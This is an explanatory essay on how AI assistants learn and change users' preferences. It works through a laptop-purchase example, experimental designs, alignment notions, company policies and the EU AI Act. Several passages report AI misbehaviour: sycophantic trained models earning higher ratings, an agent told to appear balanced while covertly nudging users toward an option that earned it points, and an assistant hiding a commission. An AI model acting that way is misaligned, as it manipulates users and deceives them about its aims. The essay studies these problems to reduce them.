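If an assistant has recorded that a user values short answers but she keeps rating long ones highly, something is wrong with the record, the ratings or the comparison between them. Chen and colleagues' analysis shows that the result can depend heavily on how the comparison is made. They asked whether people who gave a quality a higher priority also rewarded it more, and they measured the qualities in different ways.

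One way researchers checked people's stated priorities against their ratings was to compute each quality from the text of the answers. For factual and informative answers, for example, they counted numbers and capitalised words. By this measure, stated priorities had no detectable connection with ratings. The researchers also used other participants' opinions of the model that had written each answer. By this measure, people who prioritised factuality tended to give higher scores to models that others had found factual. The connection disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with opinions about a different quality, so it did not just reflect a general liking for good models.

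The problem lay at least partly in the text measures, since counting numbers and capital letters captured little of how factual an answer seemed to its reader. A developer who had used only those measures might have concluded that people don't know what they want.

Answer length had the strongest influence on ratings, though the survey had not asked about it. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher. Readers also found longer answers more factual and informative, so someone who asks for informative answers may be rewarding length without realising it. People could report their preferences about length when they discussed it directly. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations put less weight on length in later ones. An assistant may therefore learn more by asking "Do you want shorter answers?" than by asking "How much do you value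 informative answers?"

Chung and colleagues also found that readers' stated tastes were of limited use in predicting which passages they chose. Their survey asked, for example, which genres readers liked best and how much they valued rich characters, but a 150-word extract may show little of its genre or characters.

Behaviour can also be hard to interpret. In *PRISM-X*, the version a person wrote to first, or wrote to most, was the one she said she preferred only about 30 to 39 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. A person may write more to an AI because she enjoys it or because it keeps misunderstanding her.

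A match between what users say and what they choose doesn't show that the assistant left their preferences unchanged. If an assistant persuades the student that lightness matters most and then sells her a light laptop, her stated and revealed preferences will agree.

### When a prediction comes true because the user saw it

An assistant can look accurate because it moved the user towards its prediction. Suppose 2,000 customers each choose between two laptops. After a short chat with each customer, the assistant predicts which laptop she will buy. A coin flip then decides whether the assistant shows her the prediction as a recommendation or keeps it hidden while she looks at both laptops.

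| What happened to the prediction | Customers who bought the predicted laptop |
|---|---|
| Shown as a recommendation | 82% |
| Hidden | 64% |

Customers were randomly assigned to see the recommendation or not, so the two groups should otherwise be alike, and seeing it produced the 18-point difference. A developer who tested the assistant only on customers who had seen its recommendations would report 82 per cent accuracy and assume that all of it came from what the assistant had learned about them.

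In the hidden group, 36 in every 100 customers bought the other laptop. If the recommendation never put anyone off, it won over 18 of those 36, or half. If it put off three customers in every 100, it must have won over 21 of the 36 to produce the same total.

An assistant that knows nothing about its customers could also get a good score this way. If it picked a laptop at random, it would match 50 per cent of choices when the prediction was hidden. If showing the prediction led half of the other customers to switch to the recommended laptop, it would match 75 per cent. It would then appear more accurate than the first assistant does when tested fairly.

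The error gets worse if developers use the shown score to choose between versions. Suppose a second version matches 70 per cent of choices when hidden and 79 per cent when shown. It predicts customers' own choices better than the first version and influences them less, but a developer who compared only the shown scores, 79 and 82, would keep the first version.

The 18 points are not necessarily a harm, because some customers may have overlooked a good laptop until the assistant pointed it out. The 64 per cent is not entirely free of influence either, because the customers who didn't see the prediction still took part in the chat. If the assistant's questions made customers care more about price, the assistant would correctly predict that they would buy the cheaper machine, and hiding the prediction would not reveal that the questions had changed their preferences.

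### A design that separates learning from influence

An experiment can measure both learning and influence if it includes four steps:

1. **Record preferences first.** Before meeting the assistant, everyone chooses between several pairs of laptops, with full facts about each. The researchers keep these choices from the assistant.
2. **Randomise what the assistant favours.** After the assistant has asked its questions and the researchers have stored its predictions, a coin flip decides whether it favours lighter laptops or longer-lasting ones, whatever it has learned about the customer.
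3. **Keep an unassisted group.** A random third of the participants see the same laptops in random order and never use the assistant.
4. **Retest after a delay.** A month later, everyone chooses between new pairs of laptops, with full facts and no assistant.

The earlier choices measure learning, because the assistant could not have influenced them. If its stored predictions match 64 per cent of them, it has learned something, and the unassisted group's consistency between the first and last sets of choices gives an idea of how much better it could have done. The coin flip measures influence, because it has nothing to do with anyone's taste. The results might look like this:

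| Group | Chose the lighter laptop before the experiment | At purchase | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant favours lighter laptops | 40% | 62% | 47% |
| Assistant favours longer-lasting laptops | 40% | 30% | 39% |
| No assistant | 40% | 42% | 41% |

Changing which laptops the assistant favoured moved purchases by 32 points, but a difference of only 8 points remained a month later, so most of the effect was temporary. The remaining 8 points are better evidence of a preference shift, because people were choosing between new laptops and had the facts available. The small changes in the unassisted group show how much choices drift without an assistant.

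However, people who bought a light laptop may have come to value lightness by carrying it for a month. Researchers could separate this effect from that of the conversation by randomly selecting which participants receive the laptop they chose. Answering the first set of questions might also change what people want, which researchers could detect by skipping those questions for a random part of each group.

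Detecting lasting effects can take many participants. For an 80 per cent chance of finding a 32-point difference at the usual level of significance, the researchers would need about 35 people in each of the two assisted groups, if each person makes one choice. For an 8-point difference, they would need about 600 per group, plus extra people to make up for those who do not return after a month.

Existing studies have used parts of this design. The trial with professional analysts randomised what the agent favoured, but it had no randomly chosen unassisted group and no later retest. *PRISM-X* includes participants' preferences from two years earlier, but everyone talked to all four versions. Between the two rounds, the share of participants using language models every day rose from 5.3 to 32.3 per cent, and the share whose descriptions of an ideal AI mentioned personalised guidance rose from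 42.2 to 49.8 per cent. Using AI may have made people want more guidance from it, or people who wanted guidance may have used it more. We cannot tell which without a comparison group that stayed away from AI. Nobody could keep such a group for two years now, but an experiment on one kind of purchase only has to stop the comparison group from using the assistant for that purchase.

### Why satisfaction scores and simulated users are not enough

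Asking people whether they are satisfied takes much less work than running three groups for a month, but their satisfaction depends on what they know. In *Project Deal*, some people had agents that used Claude Opus 4.5, and others had agents that used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The people with the smaller model got worse deals but did not seem to notice, according to Anthropic's account in Mint. They could not see the deals a stronger agent would have made for them.

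Satisfaction ratings can also reward the wrong behaviour. The trained versions in *PRISM-X* were more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend than the others, according to a language model that scored their replies. People gave higher ratings to replies with more of either trait, even after allowing for length. Kirk and colleagues warn that these traits may be bad for users in the long run, which ratings from a 52-minute session cannot test.

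Asking customers later whether they regret a purchase solves only part of this problem. A customer who finds her laptop too heavy for her bag can report a mistake she could not have noticed in the shop. But she cannot regret missing a machine she never heard of, and she may regret a sensible choice because the battery happened to fail. If the assistant changed how much she cares about weight, she will judge the purchase by her changed preferences. In the invented experiment, customers in both assisted groups could be equally happy with their laptops after a month, even though the assistant had moved their purchases 32 points apart.

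Simulated users are even cheaper, and Kirk and colleagues tested how well they stand in for people. They had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's demographics, values and description of an ideal AI. In one condition, GPT-4o read the person's actual conversations with the four versions and ranked the versions. In another, it held its own conversations with them before ranking them.

| Who ranked the four versions | Same favourite as the person's ranking |
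|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the person's conversations | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% |

The simulated users predicted average preferences much better than individual ones. The popularity of the four versions among simulated users correlated with their popularity among people at 0.98 or 0.99. However, a high correlation is easier to get with four versions than with twenty, and the simulated users who read the real conversations put the top two in the wrong order. Simulated users can therefore help a developer discard a version that most people would dislike, but they are a poor guide to what one person wants.

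In conversation, they also chose different topics from real people, resembled one another more, and were more influenced by where a version appeared on the screen. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better. But Chen and colleagues cite another of their benchmarks, *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), in which language models given people's demographic profiles did not predict individual survey answers better than methods without a language model.

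For simulated users to be useful in measuring influence, they would also have to change their minds about as much as real people do and be about as likely to keep the new preference over the following month. A developer could check this only by comparing them with people in an experiment like the one above.

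## Which changes in preference a user could accept

An experiment with a delayed retest can show that an assistant changed what people want, but not whether the change was bad for them. Teachers, friends and novels change people's preferences too, and most people would not want to avoid all such influence. Researchers have proposed several standards for judging whether an influence is acceptable, and these lead to different conclusions even about an ordinary purchase.

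Suppose the student needs a new laptop and has never thought about repairs. Her assistant mentions that some laptops let the owner replace the battery and keyboard, and shows her one. She comes to dislike throwing electronics away, and finds she would pay extra for a repairable laptop even if it saved her nothing. Her preferences have changed, because she now values repairability apart from any savings. If she wanted the laptop only because it would last longer and save her money, the assistant would have changed only her beliefs.

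| | Price | Lightness | Battery life | Repairability | Total by old weights | Total by new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed laptop | 8 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Repairable laptop | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| Her old weights | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | | |
| Her new weights | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | | |

### Earlier preferences or later ones

If the assistant is judged by the preferences she started with, it has done her a small disservice, because the repairable laptop is 0.9 points worse by her old weights. This standard can still give an assistant a reason to change its users, even though their new preferences don't count towards its score. In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues give an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as one would make him hate it. An assistant that serves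 his original ambition will push him into that life and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

Initial preferences may also result from ignorance or deprivation. The student may give repairability zero weight only because nobody has told her that laptops differ in it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discussed adaptive preferences, which adjust to what a person can get. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that such preferences are a poor guide to how well people are doing, because women who have never had access to education or property may not say they want either. A student who has only ever been able to afford worn-out laptops might say that a short battery life doesn't bother her. An assistant that preserved her initial preferences would also preserve the effects of poverty on them.

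However, calling a preference adaptive gives other people a reason to overrule it. Someone who stops wanting an expensive laptop she will never own may have made a sensible adjustment, and she might resent an assistant that tried to undo it.

An assistant could instead follow whatever the user wants now. People usually expect this from a helper, and it would be exasperating if the assistant kept recommending sealed laptops next year, when the user no longer wants one. But current preferences can conflict with earlier instructions. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some.

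Following current preferences also doesn't determine whether the assistant should have changed them. The student rates the laptop she ends up with at 7.2 whether or not the assistant mentions repairs. If the repairable laptop were as cheap as the sealed one, she would rate it at 7.6, and an assistant trained to raise her rating would have a reason to make her care about repairs.

Alice's later endorsement of a change may not be enough to make it acceptable, because she judges it with the weights the assistant gave her. A year on, she approves because one laptop is worth 7.2 to her and the other 5.8, but those values depend on the new weights. In another version of her story, the assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health earns better ratings than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up truly satisfied with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

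A user's later regret about a change in her preferences is more informative than her later approval. An influence that changes what someone wants also tends to make her approve of the result, so if she rejects the result anyway, she probably has a good reason.

One could also combine the judgements of her earlier and later selves, giving each a share of the total. The repairable laptop is a loss of 0.9 by her old weights and a gain of 1.4 by her new ones, so buying it is a net gain unless the earlier judgement's share is more than 61 per cent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that there is no obvious way to set such shares, and that this approach treats a person as a series of moments and ignores what unites them into one life.

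### What she would want with more information

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also consider a standard under which the assistant aims at what the user would want if she knew more, or had thought harder about what she values. This standard doesn't automatically favor either her old preferences or her new ones. In the laptop example, she would need to know what repairs cost, how long the maker will sell spare parts and how often sealed batteries fail. If she would then give repairability a weight of about 0.3, the assistant has only brought forward a change she would have made anyway.

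Judging a change by what the user would want if she were fully informed and had time to think discounts any approval that depends on false beliefs. Nobody can observe what she would want under those conditions, but researchers could approximate it by giving one random group full facts from a neutral source and a week to think, while another group talks to the assistant. If 30 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second came to value repairability, the assistant probably did more than inform people. The comparison would not show which individuals the assistant had pushed too far.

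More information may not settle the matter either, because the same facts in a different order could leave an undecided student with different preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the harder problem genuine value change, in which a person's informed preferences change through drift, deliberate effort or a transformation in her life. For example, people practise an art form to come to appreciate it. If the student came to dislike waste by taking apart an old phone for fun, she was not missing any fact before, and the assistant cannot use this standard to decide which set of weights to serve.

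### How the change came about

The assistant's developers could judge the conversation instead of the preference that comes out of it. They would ask whether the influence was open, truthful and resistible:

- It was open if the student knew that the assistant was recommending repairability, and why.
- It was truthful if the assistant's statements were accurate and it did not hide the drawbacks, which here are a higher price and a slightly shorter battery life.
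- It was resistible if she could say that repairs did not interest her and still get good help with sealed laptops.

Developers can check much of this from the transcript and the assistant's instructions, without working out what an ideally informed student would want. The standard also works for undecided users, who have no earlier preference to protect. If the assistant mentioned repairable laptops in this way, the student's new preference is acceptable even though the purchase counts as a loss under her old weights.

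Resistibility is the hardest of these to verify. Telling people about an influence does not necessarily help them resist it. For example, warnings did not reduce the effect of biased writing suggestions on people's attitudes. A fair process can also end badly. An open and accurate conversation about electronic waste might leave an anxious user unable to buy anything without guilt, so it makes sense to check also whether users later regret the change.

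### When the assistant's owner profits

Now suppose the assistant's owner earns a commission on repairable laptops and their spare parts. The conversation, the machines and the student's weights are the same as before. The purchase is still a loss of 0.9 by her old weights and a gain of 1.4 by her new ones, and she is just as pleased with the laptop a year later. An ideally informed student would know about the commission, but it does not affect how easily the battery comes out.

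The verdict changes only under the process standard. If the assistant did not mention the commission, the user did not know why it was recommending repairability, so the influence was not open.

The commission also makes the other standards harder to apply, because the owner now has an interest in the answer. A company that claims its customers would value repairability on reflection is no longer a neutral judge of that claim, and it has a reason to emphasise the facts that favour repairs. Carroll and colleagues note that real systems develop under economic incentives that often conflict with users' well-being, which makes undesirable influence a greater worry than their analysis assumes.

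Profit doesn't by itself make the new preference unacceptable. A bicycle shop may teach free repair classes partly to sell tools, and people who come to enjoy repairing bicycles have little reason to object. It matters more whether the assistant would have behaved the same way without the commission. Developers could test this by giving copies of the assistant the same customers and changing only which laptops earn a commission. If the assistant brings up repairability only when repairable laptops earn one, or stays silent about it when sealed laptops do, then the commission influences what customers learn to care about.

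### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define the best behaviour for an AI that can change its user's preferences. They used the same framework of changing reward functions that explains why training can reward an AI for influencing its user.

| Notion | How it judges the AI's behaviour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment by the user's preferences at that moment | Rewards changing the user when this raises later scores |
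| Final reward | Every moment by her preferences at the end | Ignores any objection she had before the AI changed her |
| Initial reward | Every moment by her preferences at the start | Can lock her in, or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Each moment by the preferences she would have had then without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve on those preferences, and can still reward influence |
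| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but her preferences must develop as they would have without the AI | May leave the AI little it can do |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by her current preferences | Can still reward influence, such as clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | Every moment by one set of preferences that someone has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and serving it can still change her |
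| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences she could come to hold, none of which may rate the result worse than inaction | May permit only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, combines Pareto efficiency with unambiguous desirability. A course of action is unambiguously desirable if every version of the user would rate it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. The AI must choose an unambiguously desirable course that it could not improve for one version of the user without making it worse for another.

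Suppose the two sets of weights in the laptop table are the only ones the student could come to hold, and she would buy the sealed laptop without the assistant. By her old weights, the repairable laptop scores 6.3 and the sealed one 7.2, so ParetoUD forbids steering her to the repairable one. Now suppose the assistant finds a third laptop that she had overlooked, which scores 8 for price, 5 for lightness, 8 for battery life and 6 for repairability. Its overall score is 7.4 by her old weights, compared with 7.2 for the sealed laptop, and 7.1 by her new weights, compared with 5.8. The third laptop is better by both sets of weights, so the assistant may recommend it.

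Such options become rarer the more the possible versions of the user disagree. If a conversation could also turn her into someone who hates bulky, repairable machines, that version would have a veto too.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either risk harmful influence or are too cautious. Notions that let some versions of the user outvote the others can favour influence that the others would reject. Those that protect every version, or forbid any change, also rule out useful help, such as that of tutors and therapy chatbots, which are useful largely because they change people.

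The scores alone are not enough to tell which changes are good. Suppose that instead of making Bob believe in conspiracy theories, the AI suggested early-morning runs, which he would hate at first and later love. The scores could be identical, but many people would want the AI to keep suggesting the runs.

These small constructed examples prove that each notion can fail, but they don't show how often it would. They also assume that the AI knows exactly how preferences change, so a real assistant would have a harder task. None of the eight notions includes a separate test of whether the AI was honest, and deception lowers the score only if the version of the user doing the judging minds it. Rules about process, such as a ban on deception, could therefore remove some bad cases that the eight notions miss. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for a different reason, which is that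 people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of which version of a person to serve, and AI assistants might too.

### Setting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran start from the view that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. In *Constructive Alignment*, they propose that an AI should aim for the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five constraints that they call meta-preferences:

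1. **Inner coherence.** It should not set a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values against each other beyond a set limit.
2. **Reflective endorsement.** Looking back at the end of the period, she should not much prefer some readily available alternative.
3. **Bounded influence.** Her preferences should stay within a set distance of where they would be under a chosen baseline.
4. **Epistemic integrity.** The factual errors behind her preferences should not be expected to grow.
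5. **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the AI is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The student's new preference could pass most of these if the assistant told her the truth, but bounded influence may be an obstacle. Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between the preferences expected with the AI and those expected under the baseline at each point in time. The total must satisfy

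distance at time 0 + distance at time 1 + … + distance at time T ≤ B

where B is a fixed budget, and no single distance may exceed a second limit, δ. One possible measure of distance adds up the changes in her weights. Three weights fell by 0.1 each and repairability rose by 0.3, so if her preferences would not have moved without the assistant, the distance is 0.6. With δ at 0.2, the change is too large, even if she endorses it fully.

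Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits how far her preferences can ever be from the baseline. If her weights moved by a total of 0.05 a month, she would reach the limit after four months, and slower change would only delay this. A speed limit would compare her preferences each month with those of the month before. As written, the rule could stop a tutor from ever giving a pupil a lasting love of mathematics, unless the baseline also included a good teacher, and Kanwal and Tran do suggest a human tutor as the comparison for education.

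They leave open the choice of baseline, distance measure and limits, which depends partly on values. They also concede that comparison with no intervention is a poor guide when a person's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. In those cases, intervening may be the way to preserve her agency.

### Who gets to decide

That concession could give developers a great deal of authority. A company that sets the limits, picks the baseline and decides which existing preferences are harmful is free to change what its users want. The owner who earns commission on repairable laptops could declare a taste for disposable electronics socially harmful and train the assistant to correct it. In Kanwal and Tran's model, designers and institutions also control how the AI presents information and asks questions, so they have the means to make such changes.

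Kanwal and Tran reply that developers already make such choices when they design a system, and that stating the choices openly lets others scrutinize them. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a developer could stay neutral by ignoring the problem. But publishing a limit does little for users who have no say in setting it and no way to check whether the developer keeps to it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a general-purpose assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant rather than satisfy preferences, much as people expect certain conduct from a doctor or a librarian. Such an assistant would admit that it is unsure what the user wants, and would not assume that her taste in laptops carries over to phones. When a choice is hard, it would help her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It would let her values grow through exploration and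 reflection without manipulating them, and would consider other people's interests. In the original case, it could tell the student about repairable laptops, explain that they cost more, and leave the decision to her.

Everyone with a stake in the assistant would negotiate and agree on these standards, which could differ between systems. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) makes a similar case for basing alignment on agreement, because this prevents one party from imposing its view on the others. Real agreement takes a lot of time and effort, so the paper proposes quicker and easier approximations. But a company that estimates what people would agree to, without asking them, keeps much of the authority that the agreement was supposed to take away. The standards are also still vague. "Do not manipulate" helps only once people have settled what counts as manipulation,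 and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the line between legitimate and illegitimate changes in values is not obvious.

### What companies and the law prohibit

Existing rules mostly concern how AI influences people. In the October version of its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI commits not to allow their use for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a further update on 18 August 2026, and the listed changes concern teenagers, false premises and clarity about what models can do, but not manipulation.

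More specific provisions apply to the laptop case. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, says models should avoid "steering users with an agenda" and help them make their own best decisions. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, a trade press article, the rules forbid steering by selective emphasis or omission. They also forbid developers who build on OpenAI's models from presenting an assistant as neutral while it secretly pushes an agenda. A shop whose assistant posed as impartial while hiding its commission would seem to break that rule.

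In September 2025, OpenAI added a section called "No other objectives" to its Model Spec, which bars its models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. OpenAI wrote these rules for its own models, and they describe intended behaviour. It could follow them sincerely and still train a model that flatters people, as the GPT-4o update showed.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, Anthropic treats that as a warning sign. Anthropic also asks whether users would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on Claude, so the constitution combines a process standard with a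 reflective one. Claude could easily judge the commission by the disclosure test, but it would have to guess what the student would endorse on reflection.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, has the force of law but covers much less. It prohibits an AI system only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
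2. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. This causes someone to take a decision she would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or to others.

The original conversation about repairs does not meet the first condition, so it is lawful. If the assistant instead hid the commission and lied about how often sealed laptops break, it might meet the first three conditions, but paying somewhat too much for a working laptop is unlikely to count as significant harm. The lie could still be illegal, because EU consumer law separately bans misleading sales practices without requiring significant harm.

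The Article's ban also applies only if an assistant prompts a harmful decision that a court could examine, so it would not cover an assistant that gradually changed what someone wants without prompting one.

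## Ways to reduce unwanted influence

The EU's ban covers so few cases that protection against unwanted influence depends mostly on how companies build assistants and earn money from them. Companies can change how an assistant talks to users, what it stores about them, what its training rewards, and whether sponsors affect its recommendations.

### Asking before showing

If the assistant asks the student what matters to her before showing her any laptops, its shortlist can't affect her answer. She can also compare the recommendation with what she said.

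However, answering questions can make people less careful afterwards. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people judged an AI's answers to everyday problems, such as choosing earbuds or a flat. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. This group spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each answer, compared with 81 seconds for the other group, and accepted 60 per cent of answers unchanged, compared with 46 per cent. Part of this difference may be a benefit, because the AI's answers followed the preferences this group had just given. But two of every three answers broke a requirement shown on the participant's screen. The group that had answered questions accepted 52 per cent of these faulty answers, compared with 39 per cent for the other group.

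People seemed most reassured about the topics the questions had covered. They accepted an answer that broke a requirement 60 per cent of the time when the requirement concerned one of those topics, and 43 per cent of the time when it didn't. A student who has just discussed batteries with an assistant may therefore be less likely to notice that the laptop it recommends falls short of the battery life she asked for. It might help if the assistant listed her firm requirements next to the actual figures for each laptop it recommends.

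Developers can also vary the wording of questions and the order of features. To protect an individual customer, the assistant has to ask her similar questions in both orders and compare her answers, as in the earlier example of the undecided customer. This adds one question per comparison, which a customer with settled preferences may find pointless, so it makes most sense for close or expensive choices.

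### Making the case for two options

An assistant could give the best honest case for both the cheaper laptop and the lighter one. Some evidence suggests that people like to hear a case against their own choice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants facing dilemmas chose which of three AI advisers to consult. They chose the one that disagreed with their decision but argued from values they held in 40 per cent of cases, the one that shared both their decision and their values in 31 per cent, and the one that shared only their decision in 29 per cent. This result doesn't show whether hearing the other side makes people harder to steer.

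An assistant can also appear balanced while steering the user. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), researchers told an AI agent to discuss all the options in a balanced way and appear neutral, while nudging the user towards an option that earned the agent points. A user who checked only whether the agent had covered both sides could easily have trusted it.

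An assistant can affect people even when it has no side to promote. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 US adults to write advice for strangers with dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner likes the current one. Three quarters discussed one dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them reason without recommending anything. The rest read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

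On a questionnaire immediately afterwards, people who had chatted gave more weight to personal goals, such as achievement, relative to social ones, such as caring for others. Their answers had shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a 1-to-6 scale compared with those of people who had read the summary. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports a related result for voice conversations, in which a model shifted people's opinions compared with a control group even without instructions to persuade.

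A temporary shift matters if the student buys the laptop before the shift fades. A fixed comparison of the two laptops might influence her less than an open conversation. However, the study by Rahman and colleagues can't show that the summary had no influence, because every group saw AI text at that stage. But a fixed comparison is less useful, because the student can't ask follow-up questions, such as whether the lighter laptop will run her statistics software.

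### Separating facts from advice

The assistant can list prices, weights and tested battery lives first, with sources, and put its advice under a separate heading. The student can then reject the advice and still use the facts.

This protects her only if the facts are right and the list includes what she cares about, because people often don't check. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants could open the sources for each paragraph. They did so for only 46 per cent of answers when the assistant had asked no questions and 37 per cent when it had asked some, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a pilot, 21 people each saw one answer that contradicted its source and another that broke a stated requirement. Six identified the broken requirement, but only one identified the factual error. An independent catalogue would therefore be a safer source for the table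 of facts than the language model that writes the advice.

### Waiting to name a favourite

An assistant can wait to name its preferred option until the user has named hers or said she isn't sure. The main reason to wait is that an early suggestion makes people less willing to admit they don't know.

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) tested delayed help with 393 people. Participants read documents about a local civic problem and wrote an essay justifying a decision. The researchers randomly varied how long participants had and when they could use a chatbot.

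| When the chatbot was available | Essay score with 10 minutes | Essay score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had ten minutes scored significantly higher when they got the chatbot in the first third of that time than in the final third. With 30 minutes, those who got it late scored higher than those who got it early, although the differences were not individually significant. People who had 30 minutes and got the chatbot late also wrote less one-sided essays than those who never had it, with about as many arguments. The scores measure reasoning about documents, so they are only indirect evidence about preferences, but they suggest that delay is a poor idea when the user is in a hurry. If the student's laptop breaks the night before a deadline, the assistant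 should probably name its favourite immediately.

An experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) comes closer to testing preferences. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to charity. Some first said what they were inclined to do, then discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person. Neither kind of advice changed how much people gave, compared with a group that had no discussion. Stating a preference first may have protected them from influence, or the advice may have been too weak to matter. Testing the first explanation would require another group that received advice without stating a preference first.

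The assistant could also let the user decide when to see the option it recommends. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could request AI advice, and did so much less often when money was at stake. Some people who want to think through a serious purchase might therefore choose not to press a button marked "show me your pick".

Stronger prompts make the user think, for instance by asking them to explain why the AI might be wrong. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), earlier research found that such prompts can reduce overreliance, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. But *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which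 three such prompts failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

### Reflective dialogue

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, use the conversation to help people work out what they want. Their system has five steps:

1. The person comments on a few varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour.
2. A language model guesses which features she is using to judge them, and suggests others she might consider.
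3. She says which features matter and why. If her view has changed, she returns to the examples.
4. The system asks her about the new example it is least certain how she would judge.
5. The language model uses the whole conversation to predict her judgement of other cases.

In step 4, the system calculates uncertainty as 1 − |p(yes) − p(no)|, where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that she would approve or disapprove. If both are 0.5, the uncertainty is 1. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.2, and asking her would probably reveal less.

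In the first of two studies, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples among other agents behaved respectfully. In the second, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when any action would harm someone. Blair and colleagues compared the system with a version that used people's comments on examples but left out the reflective dialogue.

| Study | Accuracy with reflection | Accuracy without reflection | Average length of dialogue |
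|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful behaviour | 68% | 59% | 16 minutes |
| Self-driving car | 65% | 53% | 18 minutes |

Some of these gains may come from changing what people thought rather than learning it. Participants judged the test cases after the dialogue, and several said in interviews that the system's suggestions had made them revise their definition of respect. If the model suggests that respectful agents collect rubbish and the person adopts this idea, the model's later predictions will match her judgements better. To separate learning from influence, researchers could have people judge some cases before the dialogue and randomly vary which features the model suggests.

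The dialogue was also slower than asking for judgements. In the car study, a small neural network trained on 30 of a person's own judgements reached 79 per cent accuracy. Those 30 judgements would have taken about seven minutes, since people judged 50 cases in about 12. However, the network received a hand-made list of each case's features. In the apple study, where people's views of respect differed more, training on 30 judgements gave only 59 per cent accuracy, and reflection did better.

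Reflection therefore seems most useful when the user has not worked out her criteria and when her criteria differ from other people's. Few customers would spend 16 minutes reflecting before buying headphones, but some might before buying a car.

### A user model that can be corrected

Blair and colleagues' system shows people its guesses before relying on them, and an assistant with long-term memory could do the same. For example, its profile of a customer might include the line "There is a 73 per cent chance that price matters more to you than battery life, based on one answer you gave in March." The customer could then see how little evidence supports the guess, and change or delete it.

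People may accept a wrong description of themselves, as the jam shoppers did when they explained choices they had not made. The assistant could reduce this risk by asking "What matters most to you in a laptop now?" before showing the user what it had inferred. This adds a question, but the answer is then independent of the old profile. The question could follow the format of Saracay and colleagues' survey, which also let people reply that they were unsure or did not care. If the assistant records those replies, it has less need to invent a preference.

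Another safeguard is to let old inferences expire. Suppose the assistant moves each stored probability halfway back to 0.5 every year. An estimate of 0.73 that the customer puts price first becomes about 0.61 after one year. In the two-customer example, battery-first customers name the longer-lasting laptop 70 per cent of the time and price-first customers 20 per cent, so one such answer lowers the estimate from 0.61 to 0.31, which is below the 0.38 at which the recommendation changes. Without expiry, the same answer would lower the estimate only from 0.73 to 0.43, and the assistant would need a second one to change its recommendation. Expiry helps more when the assistant has turned a guess into a near certainty. A stored probability of 0.99 falls to about 0.75 after a year, so two contrary answers change the recommendation instead of five. But customers whose preferences have stayed the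 same will have to answer some questions again.

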